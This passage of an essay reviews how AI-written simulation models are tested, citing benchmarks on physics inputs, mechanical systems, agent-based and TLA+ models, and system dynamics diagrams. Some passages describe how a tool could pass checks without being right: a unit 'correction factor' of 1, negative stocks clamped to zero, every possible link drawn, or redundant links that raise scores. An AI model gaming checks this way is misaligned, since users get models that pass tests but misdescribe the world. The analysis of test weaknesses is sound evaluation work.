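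Their example of an open system is a person who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the person goes out because their mother has died. The statement was honest but incomplete. If a visitor instead finds the person at home revising the paper, it doesn't follow that it is raining, since the person may have decided to work despite good weather. A correct model will match the data, but concluding that a model is correct because it matches the data is the same mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent.

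Because the frimbulator test is a closed system, a program can mark the answers with complete certainty. For the same reason, that certainty doesn't carry over to models of markets or hospitals. Oreskes and colleagues make a similar point about modellers in their own field, who routinely compare a program's output with an exact mathematical solution. They consider this comparison a critical step in developing the program, but not evidence that either the program or the solution matches the real world.

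They also cite a review of five studies in which researchers compared old models' predictions with what had happened since. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. Typically, the modellers had misunderstood the system or failed to anticipate how conditions would change.

Taken literally, this argument means that no test of any kind is sufficient, because nobody can verify any model of the real world. The warning about AI tools then becomes trivial. Rykiel (1996) noted that modellers were divided on the issue, with some authors considering validation essential and others considering it impossible.

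Support for a model comes in degrees. Oreskes and colleagues accept that the more observations agree with a model, and the more varied they are, the more likely it is that the ideas behind it are sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Laudan made a related objection to sweeping claims about underdetermination, arguing that many theories may be logically compatible with the evidence without being equally reasonable. Other philosophers want to see an actual rival before they give up a well-supported theory. In the adoption example, there is a rival that is far more plausible than the model that passed the tests, because no market is infinite.

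### Would more tests of the same kind be enough?

A developer could reply that the existing tests are too few and too easy. Twenty-four texts made from template sentences are a small sample. Someone could write thousands more, with long passages, irrelevant facts and correlations that look like causes, and some could mention limits to growth.

Running more tests would be worthwhile because it would allow a more precise estimate of a tool's failure rate. If a tool passes 24 tests out of 24, its true failure rate on similar tests could be as high as about 12% (at 95% confidence). If it passes 2,400 out of 2,400, that upper limit drops to about 0.1%. Harder texts would also help to distinguish between the many tools that now score close to 100%.

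But this would only measure the same ability more precisely. The reference answer for each text would still contain only what is in the text, so the exponential model would still get full marks on the manager's sentence. A text that mentions a market limit tests whether the tool can read about limits, but not whether it notices when one is missing.

Frochte and Schmidt found a physical version of this problem. One of their tasks was to model a battery-driven motor that turns a load through a gear, using measurements of the battery current and the output speed. One agent's model matched every experiment the agent had received almost perfectly, including one the agent hadn't used for fitting, with errors of at most 1.03 times the sensor noise. The model also passed five further experiments that no agent had seen. Yet it violated conservation of energy. In the first experiment, the model's motor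 took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

In a motor of this type, the same constant determines how much torque a given current produces and how much voltage the motor generates at a given speed. The agent had fitted it as two separate constants. The torque constant was correct, but the voltage constant, battery voltage, resistance and inductance were all too low by a factor of about 1.87. Dividing every term in the voltage equation by the same number leaves the current unchanged, so the errors cancelled out. The model would have agreed with any number of further measurements of current and speed.

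A power balance, which compares the energy going in with the energy coming out, reveals the error at once, and a program can run this check in little computing time. So the developer is right that more automated tests can help, but they need to be of a different kind, and someone has to think of them. Frochte and Schmidt added the energy check only after one of the agents' models had raised a question they couldn't settle with their earlier checks. Similarly, *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that validation improved the syntax of AI-written code for fluid systems while simulation fidelity stayed at zero.

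### Is a good fit to the data enough?

Comparing a model with data seems better than comparing it with a text, because data come from the world and can reveal a limit that the manager forgot to mention. A modeller can also hold back some of the data and check whether the model predicts them.

For the new product, holding back data from the first ten weeks wouldn't help, because both models would predict the missing weeks almost equally well. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the problem is general. A curve fitted to a complete record can be very accurate, but a forecast has to be fitted to a record that is missing the future. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about where growth will stop. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) also reports an extremely wide range of possible limits when the data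 cover only the early and middle stages of growth.

These mistakes can matter a great deal. Sandberg and colleagues cite a paper from July 2020 that fitted growth curves to COVID-19 cases and predicted a total of about 14 million infections worldwide. By September 2021, the number of cases was already at least ten times that prediction.

Their main remedy is to add knowledge of the subject from outside the data. In one experiment, they tried to estimate the limit of a curve from five noisy points in its early part. The true limit was 1. Over 500 attempts, their estimates averaged 0.88 when they didn't know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did, which is less than half as far from the truth. Any single estimate was much less certain than these averages.

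Even a complete record can't show the effect of something that never changed. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) studied simulators that language models had written for processes such as loan applications. In the loan records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. One simulator ignored the recorded times and used one day for everybody, and it reproduced the history perfectly. But in a hypothetical case where an applicant finished the form in one second, the simulator still allowed a full day, so the time it predicted was a day too late. The error also affected other applicants who were waiting for the same staff.

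Programs written by two of Anthropic's Claude models gave 277 wrong answers to what-if questions, 4.4% of the total. Rejecting the answers of programs that failed to reproduce the history removed 70 of these. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues then added small tests aimed at the change each question described. For the loan example, such a test makes another applicant take an hour longer and checks that the output changes. With these tests added, only 5 wrong answers remained.

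Checking the fit to history removed about a quarter of the errors, and the targeted tests removed far more. On the platform with the most errors, however, the targeted tests also rejected 123 of the 2,052 correct answers that had passed the history check. That platform accounted for 202 of the 207 remaining errors, so the tests may help much less elsewhere. They added nothing where the programs made no mistakes or the history check had already removed them.

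People often build models to answer what-if questions. A marketing manager, for example, might want to know what would happen if the company cut its price by a third. If the price has never changed, the sales history can't show whether the model's link from price to sales is right.

### Will stronger language models close the gap?

AI progress is a more serious challenge to the argument. Translation scores for diagrams rose sharply between the 2025 and 2026 studies. *Building and Learning with Models Using AI* already credited language models with "remarkable skill" at modelling in 2025. The choice of language model also matters. In Abdul-Muumin and colleagues' study, programs written by openly available language models had error rates ten times higher than those of programs written by Claude. In Frochte and Schmidt's study, the two best combinations of language model and agent software solved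 the first four tasks every time, while almost half of the language models never matched the measurements to within the noise.

A current language model almost certainly encodes the fact that markets are finite, and it might well add the limit or prompt the manager about it. If tools routinely did this, the shortcomings of the tests might seem to matter little in practice.

Much of this is right. Newer language models may do better, and a mistake from 2025 won't necessarily happen again. But the original claim was about the tests, and a better tool doesn't change what they measure. If a stronger language model adds the market limit, the conformance score stays the same and the translation score for the manager's sentence goes down. Only a different test would show that the tool had improved. A high translation score also doesn't guarantee good causal reasoning. In early 2026, even the diagram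 tools with perfect translation scores did badly on the causal reasoning tests that Metcalf and Schoenberg ran.

Part of the gap also comes from limits in the data rather than in the tool's skill. The models of the battery-driven motor that passed Frochte and Schmidt's checks had at least eight different structures and explained the loss of energy by two different physical mechanisms. The measurements were compatible with both. Similarly, no language model can work out the size of a market from ten weeks of sales that would look the same in a market ten times as big. A stronger tool might search for market research or ask the manager the right question, which would be progress, but someone would then have to judge whether the research applies to this product. Even the optimistic *Building and Learning with Models Using AI* leaves questions of validity to the user.

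Capable agents also did better when they knew how closely their simulation models had to fit the data. Nine of the language models in Frochte and Schmidt's study could match the measurements to within the noise on at least one of the simulated devices, but they still had 58 failed runs. In 39 of those, the agent submitted a simulation model whose error exceeded the acceptance threshold even on the data used to fit it. The agents knew the noise level and could have checked this with a single division, but their instructions didn't specify how close the fit had to be. Frochte and Schmidt then reran some of the cases where this had happened often, this time stating the threshold. The agents compared their simulation models with it, and more of them passed.

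## Models that run but are wrong: evidence from other kinds of simulation

An agent can most easily check its own work by testing whether the model compiles and runs without error. Most studies of AI-written simulation code measure this property, called executability, first. It applies to stock-and-flow models and almost every other kind of simulation, but not to causal loop diagrams.

A model can run without errors and still be wrong. Suppose a tool adds road deaths to the flock of chickens instead of subtracting them. The model runs, but after a year the 100 chickens have become 2,330 instead of 314. This model fails on correctness, because the user's text said that road deaths shrink the flock. If the tool gets the sign right but the text never mentioned crowding, the model runs and matches the text, but its structural quality is poor because nothing in it limits the flock's size. Conversely,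 a model with an excellent structure can fail to run because of a missing bracket, which a programmer could fix in a minute.

The warning that basic checks aren't enough came from system dynamics, where people often disagree about what the right model is. Physicists and engineers can usually say what is right, so they can count the models that run but are wrong.

### Runnable simulations of the wrong problem

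*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) reports how often simulation inputs written by language models run but contain errors. Three models each wrote inputs for 220 physics simulations, and a verification program checked whether each input described the requested problem. Among the inputs that ran, 41% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 60% of those by DeepSeek V4 Flash contained at least one confirmed error. A test that checked only whether the inputs ran would have accepted these faulty ones. The true error rates may be higher, because the program couldn't settle every item it checked.

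Nearly all the errors were in the physics. Of the 180 faulty inputs that ran, 104 had wrong coefficients and 83 had wrong boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the edges of the simulated region. For example, the edge of a hot metal plate might be insulated or held at a fixed temperature. A solver can compute an answer in either case, so confusing the two causes no error message.

In a second test, newer language models first extracted a list of requirements from the request and then wrote the input. Four of them, including GPT-6 Sol, still made confirmed errors in 57% to 68% of the inputs that ran. GPT-6.1 Terra did much better, at 30%, but that is still too often for a user's simulation to solve the wrong problem.

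The users who most need help are also the least likely to notice that a simulation is wrong. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) uses the term "false summit" for a simulation that looks right to someone who doesn't know enough to see its errors. It discusses newcomers to semiconductor engineering, who may use AI to simulate heat, fluids and chemical reactions together. Success rates of 80% to 93% had been reported for earlier AI tools for this kind of software, but mostly on problems with only one type of physics, where mistakes tend to stop the simulation from running.

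### Pendulums, cradles and tables

AI tools do much better at simulating machines. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 language models on written descriptions of mechanical systems such as pendulums, simple vehicles and a Newton's cradle. Each language model had to write code for 50 systems with rigid parts, each in 20 versions with different masses, lengths and other values, for a total of 1,000 tests.

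A program compared each result with an expert's reference model. It checked whether the simulation ran to the end, whether the same types of parts were connected in the same way, whether they moved in the same way, and whether parameters such as mass and stiffness matched.

| Language model | Ran to the end | Same connections | Same motion | Same parameters | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
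| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.7% | 99.2% | 96.1% | 93.2% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 98.2% | 91.5% | 90.3% | 86.0% |
| Average of the eight best open models | 90.1% | 88.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% | 73.0% |
| Average of all 32 open models | 68.3% | 57.6% | 44.1% | 41.0% | 37.1% |

The eight best open models produced simulations that ran but were wrong in 17.1% of the tests, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The better language models nearly always connected the right parts, and their mistakes were mostly in details such as positions, masses and joint axes.

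In at least 29 of the 1,000 tests, Claude's machine moved correctly even though its parameters didn't match the reference. Some of those differences may be harmless, but comparing only the motion would have missed all of them.

Machines with flexible parts were harder, because the tool also had to construct the exact shape of each part. Claude Opus 4.8 got 65.4% of these completely right. One task was to stand a table on the floor, with the table's position measured from the middle of its top. If the legs are 70 cm long and the top is 4 cm thick, the middle of the top should be 72 cm above the floor. Many language models used only the length of the legs, 70 cm, which would leave the feet 2 cm below the floor. The simulation can still run, and few people would notice the error in a picture of the whole table.

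When Gerstmayr and colleagues examined the failures of the best commercial language models, they also found human errors in the task descriptions and reference models, about as many as the best AI had made itself on the rigid systems. A strict comparison can also reject a good model. For instance, an engineer can represent a spring and a damper as one component or as two, which changes the connections but not the behaviour. *Perception Before Simulation* (2026) applies the same kinds of check to AI-built models of machines, but with a far looser tolerance for differences in motion (0.1 instead of 0.00001). Tiny deviations add up over all the coordinates and time steps, and can exceed the stricter limit even when the model is correct.

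### Tools that check their own models

An AI tool can also run checks itself and revise its model until it passes. In *Creation, Evaluation and Self-Validation of Simulation Models with Large Language Models*, Möltner and colleagues built a virtual laboratory for this, where language models create mechanical simulations and validate them with simulated experiments. The leading language models soon scored close to 100% on its tasks, which is partly why Gerstmayr and colleagues, who include the same researchers, wrote harder tasks.

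Self-checking helps more or less depending on what the tool checks. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* describes a coding agent that had to translate descriptions of pipes, pumps and tanks into code for two simulation environments. In one version of the experiment, the agent had to keep revising its code until it ran. The researchers then simulated the AI-built system alongside a reference system. They counted a component as correct if its average error was at most 5% of the range of the reference values.

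In Modelica, a language in which engineers write models as equations, the requirement raised the share of the agent's component functions that ran from 69% to 92% (with the language model Kimi K2.5), but no components behaved correctly before or after. In WNTR, a Python library for water networks, the share that ran rose from 89% to 94% and the share that behaved correctly rose from 13% to 38%, though results varied so much between runs that the second increase may be luck. The agent could repair brackets and misnamed arguments, but it still chose wrong components and converted units incorrectly.

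The researchers blame a fundamental inability of language models to reason about physical laws. That is hard to reconcile with Claude Opus 4.8's results on machines, and the experiment covered only three water networks and four Modelica systems. A simpler explanation is that the agent received no feedback about the physics. It had a reason to fix code that would not run, but no way to find out that a pump was delivering the wrong amount of water.

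### Predators and prey, rebuilt from a description

In an agent-based model, a mistake in one animal's rules may show up only in the statistics of the whole population. Modellers often describe these models with the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), a standard template that should let others rebuild the model and get the same results.

In *Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?*, Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models the full ODD description of a predator-prey model and six attempts each at writing it in Python. The prey eat food that grows back, the predators eat the prey, and animals that run out of energy die. The researchers first ran each program for five time steps and eliminated those that crashed or returned output in the wrong format. They ran each remaining program 30 times for 4,000 steps under each of two sets of parameters,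 then used a statistical test to compare the populations, food supply and energy levels with those of the original model.

Thirty-five of the programs completed every run, but 15 of those produced statistically wrong results. The researchers would have accepted three of the 15 if they had tested only the first set of parameters, because those three failed to match the original only under the second set, which leads to denser populations.

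GPT-4.1 matched the original in all six attempts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in four. Both language models date from early 2025, so current ones would probably do better. But a program that matched the original could still be too slow to use. One by Grok 3 took an average of 7.7 hours for a run that takes the original 20 seconds.

The test compares one program with another, and neither has to resemble real animals. In this respect it is a harder version of causal translation, with a much longer text and a stricter comparison. The text is also unusually good, because Fachada and colleagues chose a model that its developers had designed for replication. They warn that published descriptions are often incomplete or ambiguous. *ODD+LLM* (2026) reviews 28 simulations in which language models control the agents, to find places where someone rebuilding the simulation would have to guess. When a description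 leaves such gaps, a tool can follow it faithfully and still produce a different model.

### Textbook models of real computer systems

Models of computer systems are easier to check than models of predators and prey, because researchers can run the real system and record what it does. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses such recordings to test AI-written models of eleven systems. The models are in TLA+, a language for describing exactly which states a system can be in and how it moves between them. A simulation usually follows one path at a time, whereas a program called a model checker can explore many paths through a TLA+ model to check for states that should never occur. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use TLA+ to find faults in critical software.

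The simplest of the eleven systems is a spinlock, which lets one task at a time use a resource while the others keep trying. The largest are systems such as Etcd and ZooKeeper, in which several servers have to agree with each other even if some of them fail. The evaluation has four phases:

1. **Syntax.** A parser checks whether the model is valid TLA+. Only models with a full score go on to the next phase.
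2. **Running.** The model checker executes the model, and the score is the share of the model's actions that run without error.
3. **Conformance.** The researchers record the real system at work and check whether the model can reproduce the recorded steps. In the 2025 version, the score is the share of the system's actions that the model reproduces without error.
4. **Invariants.** The model checker tests properties that the system should have. Two tasks must never hold the lock at once, for example, and a task that holds the lock must eventually release it. The score is the share of properties that hold.

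"Conformance" here means agreement with the real system, whereas in the tests for system dynamics tools it means following the user's instructions. A tool could include every action the user asked for and still score zero in the third phase.

In 2025, all four language models had conformance scores of 80% or 100% on the spinlock. On Etcd, when Cheng and colleagues gave each language model just the source code and the task, only Claude Sonnet 4 produced a model that reached the third phase. That model scored 7.7%, which corresponds to one action in 13.

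The researchers reported on newer language models in a 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers. Most models scored close to 100% for syntax, but scores for running ranged from 30% to 92%. Average scores fell to about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants.

The article attributes much of the drop to what the researchers call "textbook modeling". They had once asked Claude to model Etcd, which uses a well-known method called Raft to keep its servers in agreement. The result passed the syntax check, ran and looked polished, but it was essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with very little in it about Etcd.

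Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper got leader election wrong. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by sending each other votes, and if a server changes its vote, the new vote replaces the old one. Claude's model kept both votes, a common pattern in textbooks, so it could reach states that the real system never enters, in which a server had voted twice.

The same model also left out something that happens in every election: a server that receives a message from a later round moves to that round and then processes the message. Claude had merged these two steps into a single condition that let a server accept messages only from its own round or earlier ones, so in the model, a server in round 1 couldn't process a message from round 2.

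Neither mistake causes a syntax error or stops the model from running. The conformance phase exposed them because it now divides each recording into single steps (the state before, the action and the state after) and tests each step separately, so a developer can see exactly which action is wrong. But a recording covers only what the system happened to do. In one run, the researchers had no data on one of a lock's actions because the system never performed it during recording.

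Some of the results are encouraging. Despite their faults, the 2025 models reproduced known bugs in five of the systems. By 2026, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex could read a system's code on their own and decide what to model, and the agent Specula had full scores for conformance and invariants on the current tasks. The team that develops Specula also runs the benchmark, so it knows the tests well, but the result still shows that AI tools aren't inherently limited to textbook modelling.

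Models of society may have a similar problem. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) warns that an AI-generated structure may reflect patterns in the training data rather than the logic of the specific system being modelled. A tool that is asked why nurses are leaving one hospital could return the standard diagram of burnout and overwork, even if the real reason is that a new hospital across town pays better. The diagram would look sensible, and no recording of the hospital would show which arrows were wrong.

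### What a program can check against

Conservation laws are some of the most convenient checks because they apply even without a reference model for the case. One example is the power balance that exposed Frochte and Schmidt's impossible motor. For fluid flow, *IteraSim RAG* (2026) describes an evaluation method from an earlier tool, ChatCFD, that checks whether mass and momentum are conserved and whether the forces on the walls balance. For standard cases, the method also compares the flow with published results. A simulation that runs to the end but produces the wrong flow gets a lower score than one that produces the right flow.

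A trusted solver removes most doubts about the equations and how to solve them, but it will solve the wrong problem just as accurately as the right one. Automated tests can catch such errors only if someone has first written down what the right problem is. One researcher took four days to add Etcd to SysMoBench, mostly to get the system to record its own actions. That effort is worthwhile if the same tests can then be used to evaluate hundreds of AI-written models.

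Engineers don't always have a running system to record. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements*, used their benchmark, SysMBench, to test design models that language models had written from 151 short lists of requirements. They had GPT-4.1 break each AI-written model and its human-written reference into small claims and compare them. When GPT-4.1 was also the tool under test, the reference supported 71% of the claims in its models, but its models covered only 46% of the claims in the reference. Some of the unsupported claims must be mistakes and others may be good design choices that the human didn't make, but the score treats them all alike.

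A program can check some of the bookkeeping in the hospital model, such as whether the number of nurses changes by exactly the number who join minus the number who leave. But there is no law of nature for how overtime affects resignations, and the hospital's records cover only the staffing policies it has tried. Nobody can rerun last winter at the hospital with 20 more nurses, whereas computer scientists can restart ZooKeeper, cut off one of its servers and record what happens as often as they like.

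This difficulty long predates AI modelling tools. Larooij and Törnberg (2026), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, note that agent-based models have long had limited use in the social sciences because they are hard to ground in evidence, calibrate and validate. Using language models as agents that talk and plan like people has revived those concerns, because a simulated person can sound realistic without behaving as real people would.

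## Qualities of model structure that could be measured

System dynamics modellers had to judge models of firms and cities long before language models could write them, and they rarely had a reference model for comparison. In 1980 Jay Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17 tests, which *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* describes as covering a model's structure, behaviour and policy implications. None of the tests is decisive on its own. In *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, Sterman (1983) argued that there can be no single measure of validity, and that people gain confidence in a model by testing it in many ways.

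The main principle behind these tests is that a model should produce the right behaviour for the right reasons. Barlas (1994), in *Model Validation in System Dynamics*, explains that a system dynamics model is a theory about causes, so a critic can refute it by showing that one equation conflicts with a known causal relationship, even if the simulated curve fits the data. The modeller therefore tests structural validity first, by comparing the equations with what people know about the system and then running simulations designed to expose structural faults. Only then does the modeller check how well the model reproduces the past. At that stage, Barlas cares more about patterns, such as trends and the length of cycles, than about exact values.

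### Three wrong models of an epidemic

Barlas's experiment in *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws* shows how easily a model with a bad structure can still fit the data well. Barlas built a simulation of an imaginary epidemic and treated it as the real world. People in the simulation catch the disease, recover, stay immune for a while and then become susceptible again, so infections rise and fall about every 32 months. The population also grows, which adds an upward trend.

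Barlas then built three models of this "reality", each with deliberate faults:

- The immigration model has no births or deaths. A constant inflow of about 23 people a month replaces them.
- The permanent-immunity model removes the loop that causes the waves. Barlas tuned its population growth until waves appeared anyway.
- The simplified model leaves out several delays and minor loops, and makes up for them with adjusted parameters.

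All three models reproduced the recorded waves well enough to pass the usual comparisons with data. Barlas then set the recovery time to a million, so that almost nobody recovered. In the "real" epidemic, the number of sick people shot up and then steadily declined, because people who were visibly ill had no children and the population shrank. None of the models showed this decline. In the immigration model, for example, newcomers kept arriving no matter how many people were ill.

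Changing the birth rate also revealed a flaw in the permanent-immunity model. Halving fertility only slowed the growth of the "real" epidemic, but it lengthened the model's waves from 35 months to 60. The model produced its waves through population growth, which had little to do with the "real" waves.

Barlas hoped that all the major simulation programs would build in tests like these. A program can easily set a recovery time to a million and draw the resulting curve, but deciding what the curve should look like is harder. Barlas could look up the answer in the synthetic world, but a modeller studying a real disease has to work it out from theory, data and expert opinion.

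### Seven qualities and who can check them

Some of the old tests translate directly into criteria for AI modelling tools. The first three qualities in this table come from the list that Forrester and Senge began. The others matter especially when a tool can produce dozens of links in seconds.

| Quality | What a program can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent units | Check the units of every equation | Reject conversion factors that mean nothing |
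| Sense under extreme conditions | Run extreme cases and flag impossible values | Say what should happen when physics doesn't settle it |
| Adequate boundary | List the inputs that nothing in the model affects | Decide what belongs inside the model |
| Coverage of key concepts | Compare the model with a list of required mechanisms | Write the list |
| Necessary links only | Flag shortcuts and links that make no difference | Decide which links the explanation needs |
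| Delays in the right place | Find loops that contain no delay | Know where the real delays are |
| Traceability of links to evidence | Check that every link has a source | Judge whether the source supports the link |

Comparing a model's structure directly with the real system is crucial, but Barlas (2016) describes this comparison as highly qualitative and informal. That makes it difficult to score for a leaderboard, which is why every cell in the right-hand column is filled.

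### Units

Checking units is the easiest of these tests to automate. Suppose a tool models resignations at the hospital as

resignations = nurses × overtime

Resignations are in nurses per month, but the right-hand side is in nurses multiplied by hours per week. A program can spot the mismatch immediately. Unfortunately, a tool can also get rid of it immediately, by multiplying the right-hand side by a "correction factor" of 1 with whatever units make the two sides agree. Barlas rules this out by requiring that a model pass without scaling parameters that have no meaning in real life. A better repair would be

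resignations = nurses × normal resignation rate × (overtime / normal overtime)

The ratio in brackets has no units, and the resignation rate is a share per month, so both sides of the equation are now in nurses per month. The hospital can also look up its normal overtime and resignation rate. A program could flag every parameter that equals 1 and has strange units, and leave a person to decide which ones represent something real.

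An equation with consistent units can still be wrong, as in the chicken model that added road deaths to the flock instead of subtracting them.

### An inventory below zero

Extreme conditions reveal more. Suppose a tool models a warehouse with the equation

inventory next week = inventory now + production − shipments

and fixes shipments at 100 units a week. With normal production, the model may look fine for years. To test it, a program sets production to zero and starts with 250 units in stock:

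| End of week | Stock with fixed shipments | Stock if shipments depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | −50 | 0 |
| 4 | −150 | 0 |

By the end of week 3 the warehouse has shipped 50 units that it never had. The right-hand column uses a better rule:

shipments = the smaller of 100 and (inventory / 1 week)

After the repair, the warehouse ships its last 50 units in week 3 and then stops. The repair changes the model's structure as well as its numbers, because it adds a link from inventory to shipments. This link closes a balancing loop in which less stock means fewer shipments, which slows the loss of stock. The earlier model produced the impossible number because it lacked this loop.

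A tool could also hide the symptom by replacing any negative inventory with zero while shipments continue at 100 a week. After five weeks, the warehouse would have shipped 500 units from a stock of 250. The program would pass this model if it looked only for negative stocks, so it should also check that total shipments never exceed the initial stock plus production.

Sometimes the calculation is at fault rather than the structure. Suppose the warehouse can ship its stock in half a week, so the limit on shipments is inventory / 0.5. With 50 units left, the limit is 100 a week, and a program that calculates in one-week steps will again end up at −50. In quarter-week steps, it ships 25 units, then 12.5, and never goes below zero. A fair test would therefore repeat the run with smaller steps before failing the model.

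Faults like this get into published examples too. In *Code-First System Dynamics*, Alexander proposes a standard for AI-written Python models that would let software recover a model's structure from its code. The paper's sample model is a bathtub whose drain has a fixed base rate, so water can keep flowing out after the tub is empty. According to a comment in the code, a real drain is limited by the water level, but the example is kept simple. This simplification is reasonable in a demonstration, but an extreme-condition test would still catch the fault.

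Automated tests work best for physical stocks such as water, goods and people, which can never be negative. A bank balance can be negative, so someone has to specify which stocks cannot fall below zero. Beyond such physical limits, experts often have to judge how a model should behave. For example, if a hospital cut overtime to zero, resignations might fall, or they might rise because some nurses rely on the extra pay.

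### What belongs inside the model

A model's boundary determines which causes it explains, which it treats as outside inputs and which it leaves out. Barlas's immigration model treats population growth as an outside input even though the epidemic affects births. Whether this flaw matters depends on the model's purpose. The model reproduced the epidemic waves well under normal conditions, but it would be a poor guide to a disease from which few people recovered.

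A program can list every variable that has no incoming links. In the hospital model, this list might include pay at the new hospital across town. If the two hospitals compete for nurses, a pay rise at one may lead the other to raise its pay, which would weaken the effect of the first rise. The model should then treat pay across town as part of a feedback loop. But only someone who knows the local labour market can judge whether anything in the model should affect this variable.

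A more serious limitation is that the list of inputs can't include a cause the tool left out completely. The marketing manager's model had no variable for the size of the market, so a program would have nothing to flag. A program can detect an omission only if someone specifies in advance what a good model should contain.

### Mechanisms that experts require

In the BEAMS Initiative's causal reasoning test, the AI tool receives a short text about a real situation, such as a pandemic or a change in an organisation, and builds a model of it. A program then checks the model for bundles of variables and links that experts consider essential (how to choose those experts is a separate problem). To pass, the model must contain every variable and link in the bundle, and the links must have the right signs. The version for stock-and-flow models also checks for key stocks and flows.

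For an epidemic, a simple bundle might include susceptible people, contagious people and new infections. It would require positive links from both groups to new infections, a negative link from new infections to susceptible people and a positive link from new infections to contagious people. A tool that left out the negative link would rightly fail, because without it the epidemic could never run out of people to infect.

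The test gives no partial credit for the required links, so a model missing only one of them scores the same as an empty model. It penalizes little else. Metcalf and Schoenberg chose to ignore extra variables and links because the same text can support several valid models.

In 2026, they reported these results for the three tests of each type:

| Language model | Diagrams | Stock-and-flow models |
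|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 0% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 0% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 33% |

Across the seven language models, the tools passed 4 of 21 diagram tests and 10 of 21 stock-and-flow tests. These scores are far below those for translation, so the test clearly measures something other than translation. But it is much too short to rank the tools. One extra pass raises a score by 33 percentage points, and a tool that fails all three tests could still have a true pass rate as high as about 63% (at 95% confidence). Gemini's apparent advantage on stock-and-flow models is one extra pass each.

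Metcalf and Schoenberg suggest that better results will require either stronger language models or richer background information. They advise users to list the important variables and likely feedback loops in their request. This is sensible advice for getting a good diagram, but it changes the tool's task from causal reasoning to translation, because the user does the reasoning.

### Why the test can't detect superfluous links

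Because the test ignores extra content, a model that passes will still pass no matter how many links are added to it. Suppose a model has 10 variables and the experts require 8 links. There are 10 × 9 = 90 possible links from one variable to another. A tool could return all 90 and pass, provided that the 8 required links had the right signs. The diagram would be useless because it would show every variable causing every other variable.

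Metcalf and Schoenberg list eliminating hallucinated information, meaning content the language model has made up, as one goal of this test. The scoring rule doesn't serve that goal, because it can show that a tool has left out something important but not that it has invented something. The model iteration test does penalise unintended links, but only in models made of nonsense words.

A concept-overlap test could count both kinds of error. It would compare the variables in the tool's model with those in an expert's model, and record which ones they share. Suppose the expert's hospital model has 10 concepts, the tool's has 16, and they have 8 in common. The usual measures would be

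recall = 8 / 10 = 80%

precision = 8 / 16 = 50%

F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62%

Recall falls when the tool leaves something out, precision falls when it adds something, and F1 combines the two. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Conceptual Models*, by Vasic, Reitemeyer and Fill, defines these measures for many kinds of diagram, along with counts of missing and extra elements.

Their method requires exact matches, so "staff turnover" and "resignations" would count as different concepts. A looser comparison could match words by meaning but would also have to deal with differences in detail. Suppose the expert draws one link from delivery delay to production capacity, while the tool draws the same effect in two steps, through orders for new capacity. A link-by-link comparison would record one missing link and two extra ones, although the tool's version is more informative. *Large Language Models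 for Software Engineering Diagrams*, a 2026 review, reports the same difficulty with software diagrams and finds that matching works only with clear criteria and reference diagrams drawn at a consistent level of detail.

Comparing only the concepts avoids some of this trouble, but it ignores how they connect. A diagram with all the right variables and every arrow reversed would get a perfect score. The expert also isn't always right to leave out a concept that the tool includes, so low precision is a good reason to review the extra concepts but not to delete them automatically.

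### A shortcut in Forrester's firm

SDBot, the forerunner of the sd-ai engine, provides a real example of a superfluous link. Hosseinichimeh and colleagues, in the paper that Morecroft reproduces, gave it a passage from Forrester's 1968 study of a growing firm. When customers have to wait longer for deliveries, the firm orders more production capacity. The new capacity arrives after a delay and shortens the wait. SDBot drew this correctly:

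delivery delay → (+) capacity orders → (+) production capacity → (−) delivery delay

Multiplying the signs gives (+1) × (+1) × (−1) = −1, a balancing loop. But SDBot also drew a positive link from delivery delay straight to production capacity, which creates another loop:

delivery delay → (+) production capacity → (−) delivery delay

This loop is also balancing, since (+1) × (−1) = −1, but it skips the ordering step and the delay before new capacity arrives. Taken literally, it means the firm has a second way to expand, one that requires no orders.

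Hosseinichimeh and colleagues call the link redundant, but SDBot based it on the end of the passage, where Forrester writes that the firm raises its production capacity when deliveries take longer, so as to shorten the wait. He was summarising the process that the previous sentences had described in detail, and SDBot treated the summary as a separate fact. In a test of causal translation, a tool should draw a link for every causal statement. The extra loop would also help a tool meet a required minimum number of loops. A tool can therefore get better marks for correctness and conformance by producing a less parsimonious model.

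A program can look for such shortcuts by checking, for each link, whether a longer path leads from the same cause to the same effect with the same overall sign. Here the path through capacity orders has the sign (+1) × (+1) = +1. The direct link has the same sign, so the program would flag it.

Some shortcuts, however, represent real causal links. If the firm's managers responded to long waits by paying for overtime as well as ordering machines, overtime would raise production capacity quickly and the new machines would raise it slowly, so the model would need both links. The diagram alone can't show whether the managers use overtime this way.

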